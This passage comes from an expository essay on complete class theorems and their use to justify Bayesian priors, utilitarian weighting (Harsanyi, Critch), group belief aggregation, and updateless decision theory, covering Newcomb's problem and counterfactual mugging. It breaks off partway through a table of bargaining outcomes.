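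Christiano gave a more extreme example, in which an agent receives a stream of inputs and any function from inputs to outputs can be chosen. The agent thinks that the world may end after any number of steps, with the probability halving at each step, and that it will receive a reward if its last output before the end was the one the function prescribes. With this prior, the agent does best to follow the function at every step, however foolish the function is. Christiano concluded that the theorem isn't very interesting unless there are few possible worlds, because people who argue for expected utility usually want to show more than that every procedure fits some prior.

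A similar problem arises when economists work with real data. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) concerns a policy maker who decides whether to adopt a treatment after seeing an estimate related to its effect. When enough data would reveal the effect exactly, a 1956 result by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin implies that the rules of adopting the treatment whenever the estimate exceeds some cutoff form a complete class.

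Under *partial identification*, even unlimited data would only narrow the effect to a range. The paper proves that every rule the policy maker considers, however eccentric, is then admissible. Nobody can therefore object to a sensible rule because another rule dominates it, but economists need a further criterion to recommend one, such as the highest worst-case welfare.

Demski could reply that which prior an agent should have is a separate question, and that he only wants to show that a rational agent acts as if it had some prior. The argument does still show that. However, its appeal came from examples in which a person could improve their choice whatever the state, and in the boxes problem there is no such improvement once the likelihoods are removed. With the likelihoods, dominance is a reason to follow the hint, but only for someone who already accepts the 80% figure.

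### Utilities within each state

The theorem also assumes a number for how good each action is in each state. Demski proposes to start instead with a ranking of the actions in each state and to apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to each state separately. If the person's ranking of lotteries within a state satisfies the four axioms, they have a utility scale for that state, and the complete class argument can proceed as before.

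Taylor objected that this brings probabilities back in, because a person who ranks lotteries must already have some idea of probability. Demski answered that he was removing one assumption at a time. He still assumed the probabilities used in randomising at this step, but meant to drop that assumption a few paragraphs later. He edited the post to make the order clearer. Taylor's objection is correct about this step by itself, and Demski's answer depends on whether the later steps work.

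Another problem with using a separate utility scale for each state is that each scale's unit is arbitrary. In the example with actions (1, 10) and (10, 1), tossing a coin is optimal only if the two states are equally probable. If we measure utility in state 2 in units one tenth the size, the same actions become (1, 100) and (10, 10), and the coin toss is optimal only if state 1 has a probability of 10/11, even though the person's tastes and behaviour haven't changed.

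The weights in the theorem therefore can't be read as beliefs unless something fixes a common unit, such as an outcome that is exactly as good in one state as in another. Demski may accept this, since he describes the theorem in his post as being about a compromise between different rankings, one for each state. In the comments, he considered whether the weights might be a "caring measure" rather than probabilities, meaning how much the agent cares about what happens in each state. He thought Pareto-type arguments would justify the weights in either case. But justifying weights that may only measure caring is weaker than showing that the agent should have probabilistic beliefs.

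### Coins as part of the state

Randomising was the last place where the theorem took probabilities as given. Demski observes that a person randomises by looking at a coin and acting on the result. He can make the result part of the state, as with the hint, by splitting each state into one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. He claims that the independence axiom then follows from admissibility, because a Pareto improvement can undo any violation of it.

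Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Now suppose they must make the same choice before two coins are tossed, and they get nothing unless both land heads. This time they prefer the gamble on $45, perhaps because a 20% chance of $45 seems better than a 25% chance of $30. This violates independence, since the only change was to add the same 75% chance of nothing to both options.

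| Plan | Both coins land heads | Any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money | $30 | Nothing |
| Take the wheel | A spin for $45 | Nothing |

If we treat the two columns as states, the plan to take the money dominates the other because the person ranks it higher in the left-hand column and the two plans are equal in the right-hand one. Switching to it is the improvement Demski has in mind.

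The repair works only if the state doesn't specify where the wheel stops. If it does, the wheel pays $45 in some states and nothing in others, while the other plan pays $30 in every state, so neither plan dominates. The coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) has the same problem. If heads and tails are separate states, the toss pays 1 in two of the four states, where the action (2, 2) pays 2. So if the state includes every source of chance, dominance no longer rules out (2, 2), which was Demski's main example. He needs some other way to justify comparing actions by their average payoffs.

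The repair also assumes that the person's ranking in one column doesn't depend on what would have happened in the other. Consider a parent with one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent would slightly rather give it to Ann, who had a bad day, than to Ben, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. These preferences also violate independence. Take heads and tails as the states, and suppose Ann gets the treat on heads and Ben gets it on tails. Giving it to Ann outright has the same result as the toss on heads and a better one on tails, so by this reasoning the parent should give it to her without a toss.

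The parent can reasonably reply that giving Ben the treat after a fair toss is different from just giving it to him, because Ann had an equal chance. How good it is to give Ben the treat after tails depends on what the parent would have done after heads. A defender of the axiom can count "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" as a separate outcome, and then the parent no longer violates independence. But if we can always redescribe outcomes in this way, the axiom rules out very little.

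Savage's sure-thing principle contains the same assumption. Under this principle, someone considering the friend's offer ignores the right-hand column, where both plans pay nothing, and chooses between $30 and the wheel. Savage states the principle as a postulate that people can examine and reject, as many of Ellsberg's subjects did. Demski's version builds the assumption into the set-up by starting with a separate ranking for each state.

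*An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) lists independence and *monotonicity* as separate axioms in a later form of Savage's theory. Under monotonicity, one act is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state. Demski in effect treats the results of the coin as states and derives independence from monotonicity. The parent rejects monotonicity in that case, so the derivation gives them no reason to accept independence.

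In the comments, Demski and a reader called cousin_it discussed "nosy" preferences, which are preferences an agent would hold in one possible world about what happens in another. For example, an agent might be unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and the values it would hold in one possible world might include wishes about how much meat people eat in the other. cousin_it thought such preferences were irrational and not worth modelling. Another reader disagreed, and Demski was undecided.

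Cousin_it had worked with a more general approach, in which an agent has no probabilities, only a utility for each combination of outcomes across all possible worlds. Such an agent could consistently have the parent's preference. Demski said he wanted to move to this setting eventually, but preferred to understand the classical one first and "break things one at a time".

In 2024 a reader, martinkunev, questioned this step. He asked Demski why independence would follow from admissibility, since it seemed to him to follow only from assuming that all the probabilities are independent, so that coin tosses can replace them. Nobody has replied in the thread. Martinkunev was right that the argument needs independent coins. If someone thinks that a coin tends to land heads when the prize is in box A, the coin gives them a hint about the prize, and tossing it no longer randomises their choice of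 box. But independent coins are not enough, since the parent's coin is fair and independent of everything else.

### Infinite utilities and an unfinished proof

Demski's last change is to drop the continuity axiom. Someone who would like an extra dollar, but would not accept any risk of death for it, however small, violates that axiom. The axiom would require some gamble between the dollar and death to be exactly as good as having neither. To represent this person's preferences with utilities, we have to make death infinitely worse than losing a dollar.

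Demski allows this by replacing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with one by Marcus Pivato about *separable* preferences. A preference is separable if the ranking of what happens in some places doesn't depend on what happens in the others. Here, the places are the possible results of the coins. In the most general case, the resulting utilities are surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Demski adds that readers who dislike infinite utilities can assume they never occur.

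He considers it more important that probabilities are no longer needed at the start, because the coins now represent them. In Pivato's theorem, the value of a plan is the sum of contributions from the different results. For instance, if a person regards all four sequences of two tosses as interchangeable, a prize for two heads counts for a quarter as much as the same prize for every sequence. This supplies the averages that disappeared when the coins became part of the state.

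The argument instead requires the person to regard the sequences as interchangeable, which is close to believing that the coins are fair, and to have separable preferences, which the parent does not. Demski has therefore replaced the independence axiom and the given probabilities with assumptions that may be easier to accept, but he has not derived the axiom or the probabilities from dominance alone.

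He described all this in a few paragraphs, apologised for the brevity, and wrote that a detailed version was in progress. None of the later posts that link to his essay appears to be that version, so the treatment of coins and continuity remains a sketch.

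## Groups choosing together: Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems

The complete class theorem also applies to groups. Demski points out that its proof needs only a list of numbers for each option and the freedom to randomise, so each number can be a different person's utility instead of the result in a different state of the world. If we leave out the observations, the options become things a group could do together. An admissible option is then *Pareto-efficient*, meaning that no available alternative is better for someone without being worse for someone else. The separating hyperplane now gives a weight for each person instead of a probability for each state.

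Suppose two friends are choosing a holiday. The options are again (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), but the numbers are now the first friend's utility followed by the second's. Each friend has a favourite, and (2, 2) is a compromise that neither likes much. As before, a fair coin toss between the other two options is better, because it gives both friends a higher expected utility. The toss is optimal if the friends' utilities are weighted equally.

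Demski calls this "an amusing mathematical pun" and warns that two things can have the same derivation without being the same. He also claims in his post that everyone's weight is positive. As with full-support priors, this is guaranteed only when everything is finite.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The result is close to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a modern statement. There are finitely many people and outcomes. Each person has a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, and there is also an overall ranking, which we can think of as the group's. The theorem has three conditions:

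1. The overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each person's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, so does the overall ranking. If, in addition, someone ranks A strictly higher, the overall ranking does too.

It follows that the overall ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, with a positive weight for each person. (Greaves leaves out the weights by choosing the scale of each person's utility to suit.)

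The third condition makes the group indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, so the group's expected utility depends only on the members' expected utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and, by the first condition, the group's as well. The function that takes the members' expected utilities to the group's therefore preserves averages, so it is a weighted sum plus a constant.

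The hyperplane argument doesn't need the first condition. It shows that some set of weights fits a given efficient choice, but the weights may differ for the next choice. Harsanyi gets one set of weights for all the group's choices because he assumes that the group already ranks every lottery as an expected utility maximiser would.

The parent with one treat and two children shows what this assumption rules out. Suppose the treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it and 0 to the other. Tossing a coin gives each child an expected utility of 0.5. This is optimal for equal weights, but so is giving the treat to either child without a toss. A parent who strictly prefers the toss to either of those options violates Harsanyi's first condition, even though the toss is efficient. Peter Diamond questioned this condition in 1967.

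The third condition doesn't have to hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) keeps the expected utility axioms and shows that if a decision maker comes close to respecting unanimous preferences, their utility function is close to a weighted sum.

Demski considers Harsanyi's theorem the best justification for utilitarianism. He claims that people who care about others, and groups that decide rationally, should add up utilities, but not that the theorem forces anyone to be an altruist. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that these utilities may not measure well-being. In the earlier example, a week at home had a utility of 0.7, with the wet tent at 0 and the sea at 1. Perhaps home is only halfway between the two in well-being, and its utility is higher because the person dislikes risk.

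Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no single definite scale. If so, Harsanyi could reasonably choose one, and the disagreement is mostly about words. This answers the charge that he confused two quantities, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use his scale when deciding how much one person should give up for another.

### Unequal weights

Utilitarians traditionally count a benefit to one person as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Taylor pointed out in the comments on Demski's post that the theorem does not imply this, since a group could give one member a weight of 99 and another a weight of 1. In a reply added to the post, Demski compares this with the case of a single agent, where the theorem shows only that there is *some* prior, and people have further reasons to prefer priors that are spread out. Likewise, further reasons can favour equal weights.

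This reply is fair, but it means the equality in utilitarianism needs a separate justification. It also leaves open what "equal" means, because each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, as each state's did.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) adds conditions to Harsanyi's to obtain equal weights. Its proof uses "polar" alternatives, each the best on the menu for one person and the worst for everyone else. If everyone's utilities run from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, the weighted sum for a polar alternative equals the weight of the person for whom it is best. A planner who is indifferent between these alternatives must therefore weight everyone equally.

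In another of Harsanyi's arguments, an observer ranks societies as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in them. An observer who maximises expected utility would then rank societies by average utility, weighting each person equally because the chances are equal.

### How the group made its choice

Taylor was mainly talking about groups when she said that a theorem can rationalise a choice without describing how anyone made it. Her example was a bargaining rule that John Nash proposed in 1950, in which two people choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains. A person's gain is how much better off they are than they would be without an agreement.

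Suppose two people are dividing £1, each person's utility equals the money they receive, and they get nothing if they can't agree. The efficient outcomes (x, y) lie on the line x + y = 1, and the product xy is largest at (0.5, 0.5). No weighted sum of their utilities singles out this even split, because equal weights make every division of the £1 equally good and unequal weights favour giving it all to one person.

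Now suppose a sponsor doubles whatever the second person receives. The frontier becomes 2x + y = 2, and Nash's rule picks (0.5, 1), which is still an even split of the original pound. This outcome is optimal only if the first person has twice the weight of the second, and those weights again make every point on the frontier equally good. With the equal weights from the first problem, the second person would receive everything.

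The weights in these examples are inversely proportional to the gains, which are 0.5 and 0.5 in the first example and 0.5 and 1 in the second. This always holds for Nash's rule when both people gain. On a curved frontier, weights can single out the outcome Nash's rule picks, but calculating those weights requires already knowing the outcome.

People who use Nash's rule therefore always choose efficiently, but they don't have a fixed set of weights, so they can't have the kind of overall ranking that Harsanyi assumes.

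Taylor thought this also counts against Bayesianism, because the argument can be repeated with two states in place of the two people. Someone who picks the option with the largest product of utilities acts as if state 1 had a probability of one half in the first problem and two thirds in the second, even though they learned nothing about the states between the two problems. Each choice is admissible, and a Bayesian could have made either one, but the person isn't using a prior.

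Demski largely agreed, and elsewhere in the thread he suggested an alternative: bargaining that deliberately stops short of the efficient frontier. Suppose one person thinks an even split is fair and the other demands 60%. The first might accept only deals that give the other no more than half, even if some of the money is wasted, so that the other gains nothing by demanding more. Demski thought this might be the start of a "non-Bayesian" decision theory, because such a person has a reason to turn down some Pareto improvements. It departs further from the theorem than Nash's rule does, since Nash's rule always gives an efficient outcome.

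The reader cousin_it replied to Taylor's objection with a way for several AIs to merge into one and reach any efficient outcome. They could give the merged AI a weighted sum of their utility functions, which is enough to reach the corners of the frontier. They could add a tie-break, such as "maximise U + V, and if there is a tie, maximise U". Finally, they could choose at random between several such instructions before creating the merged AI.

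Taylor asked why they would need the tie-break, since every point on a flat part of the frontier is a mixture of that part's corners. Cousin_it was thinking of a frontier on which a flat part runs smoothly into a curve. The point where they meet is not a corner, and the only weights that make it optimal also make the whole flat part optimal. A tie-break in favour of one of the AIs can select that point. Taylor accepted this, and cousin_it agreed that the problem goes away "if things are finite enough".

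With the undoubled pound, the AIs could toss a fair coin between weights that favour the first AI and weights that favour the second. Each would expect 0.5, although one would end up with nothing. This shows how to carry out an efficient agreement, but the AIs still need another way to decide which one to make. In a separate comment, cousin_it wrote that the theory "sheds no light" on choosing the weights.

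### Critch's theorem: people with different beliefs

So far everyone has agreed about the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people, companies or countries that build a machine to act for both. They have different utility functions and beliefs about the world, and they choose the machine's policy before it observes anything. They can randomise between policies.

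Let E₁ and E₂ be averages taken with the first and second owner's own probabilities. By the hyperplane argument, an efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights w₁ and w₂. Now suppose the machine has made a series of observations h. What it does next matters only if h occurs, and each owner counts that case in proportion to how probable they thought h was. The machine must therefore maximise

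w₁P₁(h) · E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h) · E₂[U₂ | h],

where P₁(h) and P₂(h) are the probabilities that the owners gave to h, taking the machine's own actions as given. Each owner's weight has been multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, which is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose the two owners start with equal weights. Each day, one gives some event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, regardless of what happened on other days. If the event happens on the first day, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. If it happens again on the second day, the ratio becomes 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1. If it doesn't happen on the second day, the ratio returns to 1 to 1. An owner who gave zero probability to something that then happens loses all their weight permanently.

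Critch proves the theorem by imagining a hidden coin that decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility function counts. The weights are the probabilities of the coin's two sides, and a machine that updates them on what it observes is an ordinary Bayesian. He admits that this mixes facts with values in an unnatural way, since no such coin exists. But he suggests that someone compromising in this way between several outlooks might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

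In the paper's main example, Alice and Bob have a robot that divides a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20, and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects 27, because each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake.

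A robot with fixed weights can't do this. It gives one person the whole cake only if that person has at least two thirds of the weight, and otherwise splits it. Under Critch's rule, weights that start equal become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour if the cake is red and 9 to 1 in Bob's favour if it is green. The robot then settles their bet by giving the whole cake to the person with more weight.

If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Critch calls this case Harsanyi's formula. This case still concerns one policy, though, and doesn't assume that the group ranks all lotteries.

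*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a version of the theorem with a stricter definition of efficiency. Critch had counted a policy as efficient unless another was better for *both* owners. The 2017 paper also rules out a policy if another is better for one owner and no worse for the other. It still claims that a policy is efficient if and only if it fits some weights, and it allows a weight of zero. The "if" half is false under this definition, for the same reason as in Demski's edited theorem. A machine that gives Bob no weight may ignore a chance to help him without making Alice worse off.

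Both papers assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Otherwise Alice might realise that Bob has seen something she hasn't and want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might even trade some of her weight for the information.

### Futarchy

Demski jokingly calls this "Critch's Futarchy theorem". Futarchy is a form of government proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, with the motto "vote on values, but bet beliefs". People vote on what the government should aim for, and betting markets determine which policies are likely to achieve it. Someone who bets badly loses money and some influence over policy, but keeps an equal say over the government's aims. Under Critch's rule, they also lose influence over the aims, because they are betting with their share of control.

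According to Demski, Critch's analysis shows that Hanson's version can be strictly improved on. The improvement is in what people expect when they agree to the rules. Alice and Bob both expect to do better, for example, but one of them will end up without cake. Critch didn't propose his rule as a system of government.

Demski worries that the rule is harsh. He suggests that people wouldn't bet away everything, and that the winners would want to look after the losers. The theorem already allows for both, since the owners' utility functions can include concern for each other and a strong dislike of ending up with nothing.

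But a dislike of ending up with nothing doesn't always protect people for long. Suppose half a cake is worth 28 instead of 20. After one observation that favours Alice by 9 to 1, giving her everything scores 9 × 30 = 270 and splitting scores 10 × 28 = 280, so the robot still splits. After a second such observation, the weights are 81 to 1. Giving Alice everything then scores 81 × 30 = 2,430 and splitting scores 82 × 28 = 2,296, so Bob gets nothing.

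A reader called rk asked whether people with unusual preferences and crazy beliefs would eventually have no influence. Demski said they would, and gave the libertarian defence that nobody is entitled to stop people from betting away their own influence. He added that giving free credit to those who had lost all their influence would weaken everyone's incentive to bet sensibly. But he also noted that someone who gets nothing from the system has no reason to cooperate with it. Critch's theorem leaves this problem out, because the owners in it make no further decisions once they have chosen the policy.

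The rule also doesn't distinguish between subjects. Someone who is wrong about the weather loses influence over medical decisions, even if their medical predictions are excellent. Demski thought a realistic system should separate the two.

### Combining beliefs and values

Critch's machine has no single set of beliefs and no fixed values. Economists have also asked whether a group whose members differ in both beliefs and values could act like one rational person. Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (1979) gave an early negative answer for groups that combine members' beliefs separately from their values.

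Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995) assumes that the group and each of its members satisfy Savage's axioms, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values are diverse enough, the group can meet a weak form of the unanimity requirement only by adopting one member's preferences, as in a dictatorship. A stronger form, like Harsanyi's third condition, rules out even dictatorship unless all members have the same beliefs or the same values. There are exceptions when some members' beliefs or values are mixtures of the others'.

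The cake example shows how the conflict arises. Neither Alice nor Bob cares about the cake's colour, so a group with one set of values would rank the ways of dividing it the same way whether it was red or green. Such a group would not give the whole cake to Alice in one case and to Bob in the other, unless the group was certain of the colour. If it gave Alice and Bob equal weight, it would split the cake, even though both prefer the bet.

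Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, point out that two kinds of dominance conflict here. Every person expects to do better with the bet. But splitting the cake gives a higher total utility in every state, because the total is 40 whatever the colour and the bet gives only 30. They propose that the group should have to accept an option only when it is better in both senses.

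Mongin later called agreements like Alice and Bob's *spurious unanimity*. Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about the colour, and one of them will be disappointed. Most proposed solutions therefore weaken the requirement to respect unanimous preferences. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) describes several of these solutions.

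Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group should have to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities of the relevant events. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its beliefs a weighted average of their beliefs. Alice and Bob disagree about the colour, so the group may ignore their wish to bet.

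But people can agree on a probability for bad reasons. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Alice has learned that it isn't state 1, and Bob has learned that it isn't state 2, so both now give state 3 a probability of one half. A plan that pays each of them 3 in states 1 and 2, and nothing in state 3, looks better to both than a certain payment of 1. If they pooled what they know, they would see that it is state 3 and the plan pays nothing. Mongin and Marcus Pivato call this *complementary ignorance*. The 2004 condition would still require the group to choose the plan.

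When a group takes the arithmetic average of its members' beliefs, the result also depends on whether they average before or after updating on evidence. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then see evidence that is four times as likely if the event is true. Averaging first gives 0.5, which updates to 0.8, but updating each person's belief first and then averaging gives about 0.72. Franz Dietrich showed in 2021 how to obtain geometric averages instead, which avoid this problem and give 0.8 in either order here.

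Mongin and Pivato argue for separating what a group should believe, which is a question about evidence, from how it should weigh its members' interests, which is a question of ethics. Pivato and Tchouante do this with events on which people nearly agree even when their other beliefs are very different. Two people may disagree about whether tomorrow will be hot and still both think there is about a 10% chance that the fifth decimal digit of the temperature will be a 7. They agree even more closely about later digits. If the group has to respect unanimity only in the limit of such cases, its utility must still be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but its beliefs can be anything. A separate condition, about choices in which everyone wants the same outcomes, keeps the group's beliefs within the range of its members' beliefs.

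Critch keeps full unanimity but gives up the group's rationality in Savage's sense. With equal starting weights, his robot scores always splitting the cake at 20 and always giving it all to the same person at 15. It prefers the bet, which scores 27 and gives the whole cake to Alice or Bob depending on the colour. In each state, the bet therefore produces a result that the robot ranks below a split when both are certain. This violates Savage's third postulate, so Mongin's theorem doesn't apply to the robot. In a draft of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2022) note that Yves Sprumont also kept full unanimity, and that his groups don't maximise expected utility in Savage's sense either.

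Which requirement to give up depends partly on who is choosing. Critch was thinking of countries that might build competing machines if they can't agree to share one. Each country will judge an agreement by its own expectations. A government dividing the cake has less reason to respect the bet, since it knows that one of the two must be wrong about the colour.

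## Newcomb's problem: when the choice affects the state

In every example so far, the person's choice has not affected which state is actual. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and betting on red doesn't change what is in the urn. When the choice does affect the state, dominance can lead to terrible advice.

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing adds 10 to the student's utility and studying subtracts 1. If the states are "pass" and "fail", studying yields 9 or −1 and not studying yields 10 or 0, so not studying dominates. But suppose the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without. Studying then has an expected utility of 8, and not studying only 2. The mistake is using "pass" and "fail" as the states, because studying affects which one occurs. A better list would include a state in which the student passes only by studying.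 Studying is better in that state, so not studying no longer dominates.

Everyone agrees about the exam, but *Newcomb's problem* is harder because people disagree about whether the choice affects the state. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor that is nearly always right sets out a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

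### Two lists of states

The same choice can go into a table in two ways.

| Choice | Box full | Box empty | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the states are "box full" and "box empty", two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each. One-boxing is therefore dominated, and no prior over these states makes it optimal, since its expected payoff is always $1,000 lower.

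If the states are "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", neither choice dominates. Let q be the probability that the predictor is right, and treat dollars as utility. One-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,000,000q, and two-boxing has 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q. One-boxing is therefore optimal when q is at least 0.5005, which is slightly better than a coin toss.

The two tables lead to different choices because a prior assigns each state one probability, whatever the person does. If the predictor is 99% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers, the box is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, so no single probability that the box is full can represent both groups. One-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

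Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and nothing the person does now can change that. The person can still affect whether the predictor was right. If the box is full, taking only that box makes the prediction correct, and taking both makes it wrong. Two-boxers therefore think the list that favours one-boxing is the one that repeats the student's mistake. One-boxers answer that the predictor's accuracy is the same for everyone, while the contents of the box vary with the choice.

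Two-boxers and one-boxers both want states that are independent of the choice, but two-boxers mean that the choice doesn't *cause* the state, and one-boxers mean that it doesn't change the state's probability. The complete class theorem assumes a list of states that the choice does not influence. Its proof works equally well with either side's list, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

Demski suggests thinking of a state as something that determines the outcome of each action, so that the agent is uncertain only about which state is actual. Taken literally, this requires a longer list of states, each specifying how the contents of the box depend on the agent's choice.

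| State | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Full whatever the person chooses | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty whatever the person chooses | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full only for one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Full only for two-boxers | $0 | $1,001,000 |

Neither choice dominates here. Someone who rules out the last state should take one box if they give "full only for one-boxers" a probability of at least 0.001. A committed two-boxer gives that state a probability of zero, reasoning that the box is already sealed. The disagreement is now about the prior, which the theorem does not restrict.

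Randomising also causes trouble, because the hyperplane proof needs the halfway point between the two rows to be available. In the "predictor right" column, that point is $500,500. But in Nozick's version, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the person to randomise, so someone who tosses a fair coin and is correctly predicted to do so averages $500.

### Choosing a policy before seeing anything

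Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009. An agent that follows it picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and carries out that policy whatever it observes, rather than updating its probabilities on the observations and choosing again. In Newcomb's problem, the agent compares the policies of one-boxing and two-boxing, expects the predictor to respond to whichever policy it has, and so takes one box.

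A complete class theorem looks well suited to this theory because both compare whole policies using a prior that the agent holds before any observation. In the umbrella problem, judging policies by this prior led to the same choice as waiting for the forecast and then updating.

*Counterfactual mugging* is a problem where it does make a difference. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) uses a version in which Omega, a perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the person $10,000 only if they would have paid the $100 after tails.

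Someone who has seen the coin land tails and updated on it gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing, so an updateless agent pays.

Wald's formula for risk does not quite cover this case, because it computes the loss in a state from the action the person takes after what they observe in that state. Here the payoff after heads depends on what the person would have done after tails. The hyperplane argument still works, since it requires only a payoff for each policy in each state. Paying yields 10,000 after heads and −100 after tails, and refusing yields 0 in both, so neither policy dominates. Paying is optimal if the prior probability of heads is at least 1/101, and refusing is optimal if it is lower. The theorem therefore allows either policy, although only paying is optimal for someone who thinks the coin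 is fair.

Dominance does rule out refusing in a symmetric version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and also pays $10,000 if the person would have paid after the opposite result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 after either result, while someone who always refuses gets nothing. This argument for choosing policies in advance needs no probabilities. A two-boxer will still object that Omega has already made its predictions by the time it asks, and that if the states include those predictions, refusing is better by $100 in every state.

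### Doing without probabilities

In the comments on Demski's 2018 post, cousin_it extended the idea of choosing policies to agents that have utilities over combined outcomes instead of probabilities. In the mugging, such an agent would compare "$10,000 richer after heads and $100 poorer after tails" directly with "no change after either". It doesn't need to update, because it chooses once among whole combinations.

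The complete class theorem then tells us little about a single agent, because it requires a separate score for each state and this agent has only one score overall. The theorem still applies when two such agents merge, where it gives each agent a weight.

Cousin_it thought that Demski and Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, might be overestimating the usefulness of probabilities. His example was the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, in which Beauty goes to sleep and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, each time with no memory of any other waking. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Cousin_it answered that it depends on her utilities over combined outcomes. Suppose that at every waking she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she cares about her total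 winnings, she should pay up to 33 cents, because after tails she would buy two losing tickets. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she should pay up to 50 cents.

Garrabrant had written an essay called *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*. In physics, two events are space-like separated when they are too far apart for either to affect the other. Demski described Garrabrant as claiming that Pareto-type arguments won't apply once an agent correctly accounts for its control over certain things. Demski therefore didn't think cousin_it's point settled the matter, because the argument for the weights appeals to Pareto improvements whatever the weights represent, and Garrabrant was questioning that appeal.

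Demski's underlying question was whether the theorem can make sense in a logical setting, where sentences may refer to themselves. The difficulty is easiest to see when the agent is a computer program that is uncertain about mathematics. The program's output is itself a mathematical fact, so a state that settles all such facts also settles what the agent does. The theorem requires a number for every action in every state, but a state in which the agent takes one box has no obvious entry for what happens when it takes both.

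Cousin_it replied with what he called a very vague idea. He thought Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, was already "updateful" because it can learn that a sentence is true, so building updateless reasoning on it might be as futile as building it on probabilities. He suspected that something would have to replace first-order logic, the usual language for such axioms, but had no idea what.

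### Hypotheses that bargain

An ordinary Bayesian can often correct a strange prior as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps judging policies by its original prior, so a bad one does lasting damage. The theorem guarantees only that *some* prior fits an admissible policy, not that the prior is reasonable.

Demski's 2024 essay, subtitled *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, illustrates this with Lizard World. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world whose lizards reward anyone with a policy of refusing counterfactual muggings. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse muggings even after it has overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. A commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian could also spend a lifetime avoiding apples because a god might reward this after death. Demski agreed but thought the problem was worse for UDT, because evidence can lower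 an ordinary Bayesian's probability for the god, while an updateless agent keeps using its prior probability for the lizards.

Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week to ask for another $100 based on the *same* coin toss. UDT recommends paying every time. He suspects that many readers who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week.

He explores a remedy, which he credits to Garrabrant and a forum user called Diffractor, that treats the possibilities as if they were parties bargaining over the agent's policy. A footnote gives a small example in which Omega asks five times about one coin and the person starts with $500. The person maximises the product of their final wealth after heads and their final wealth after tails, as in Nash's bargaining rule, rather than their expected wealth.

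| Times the person says yes | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
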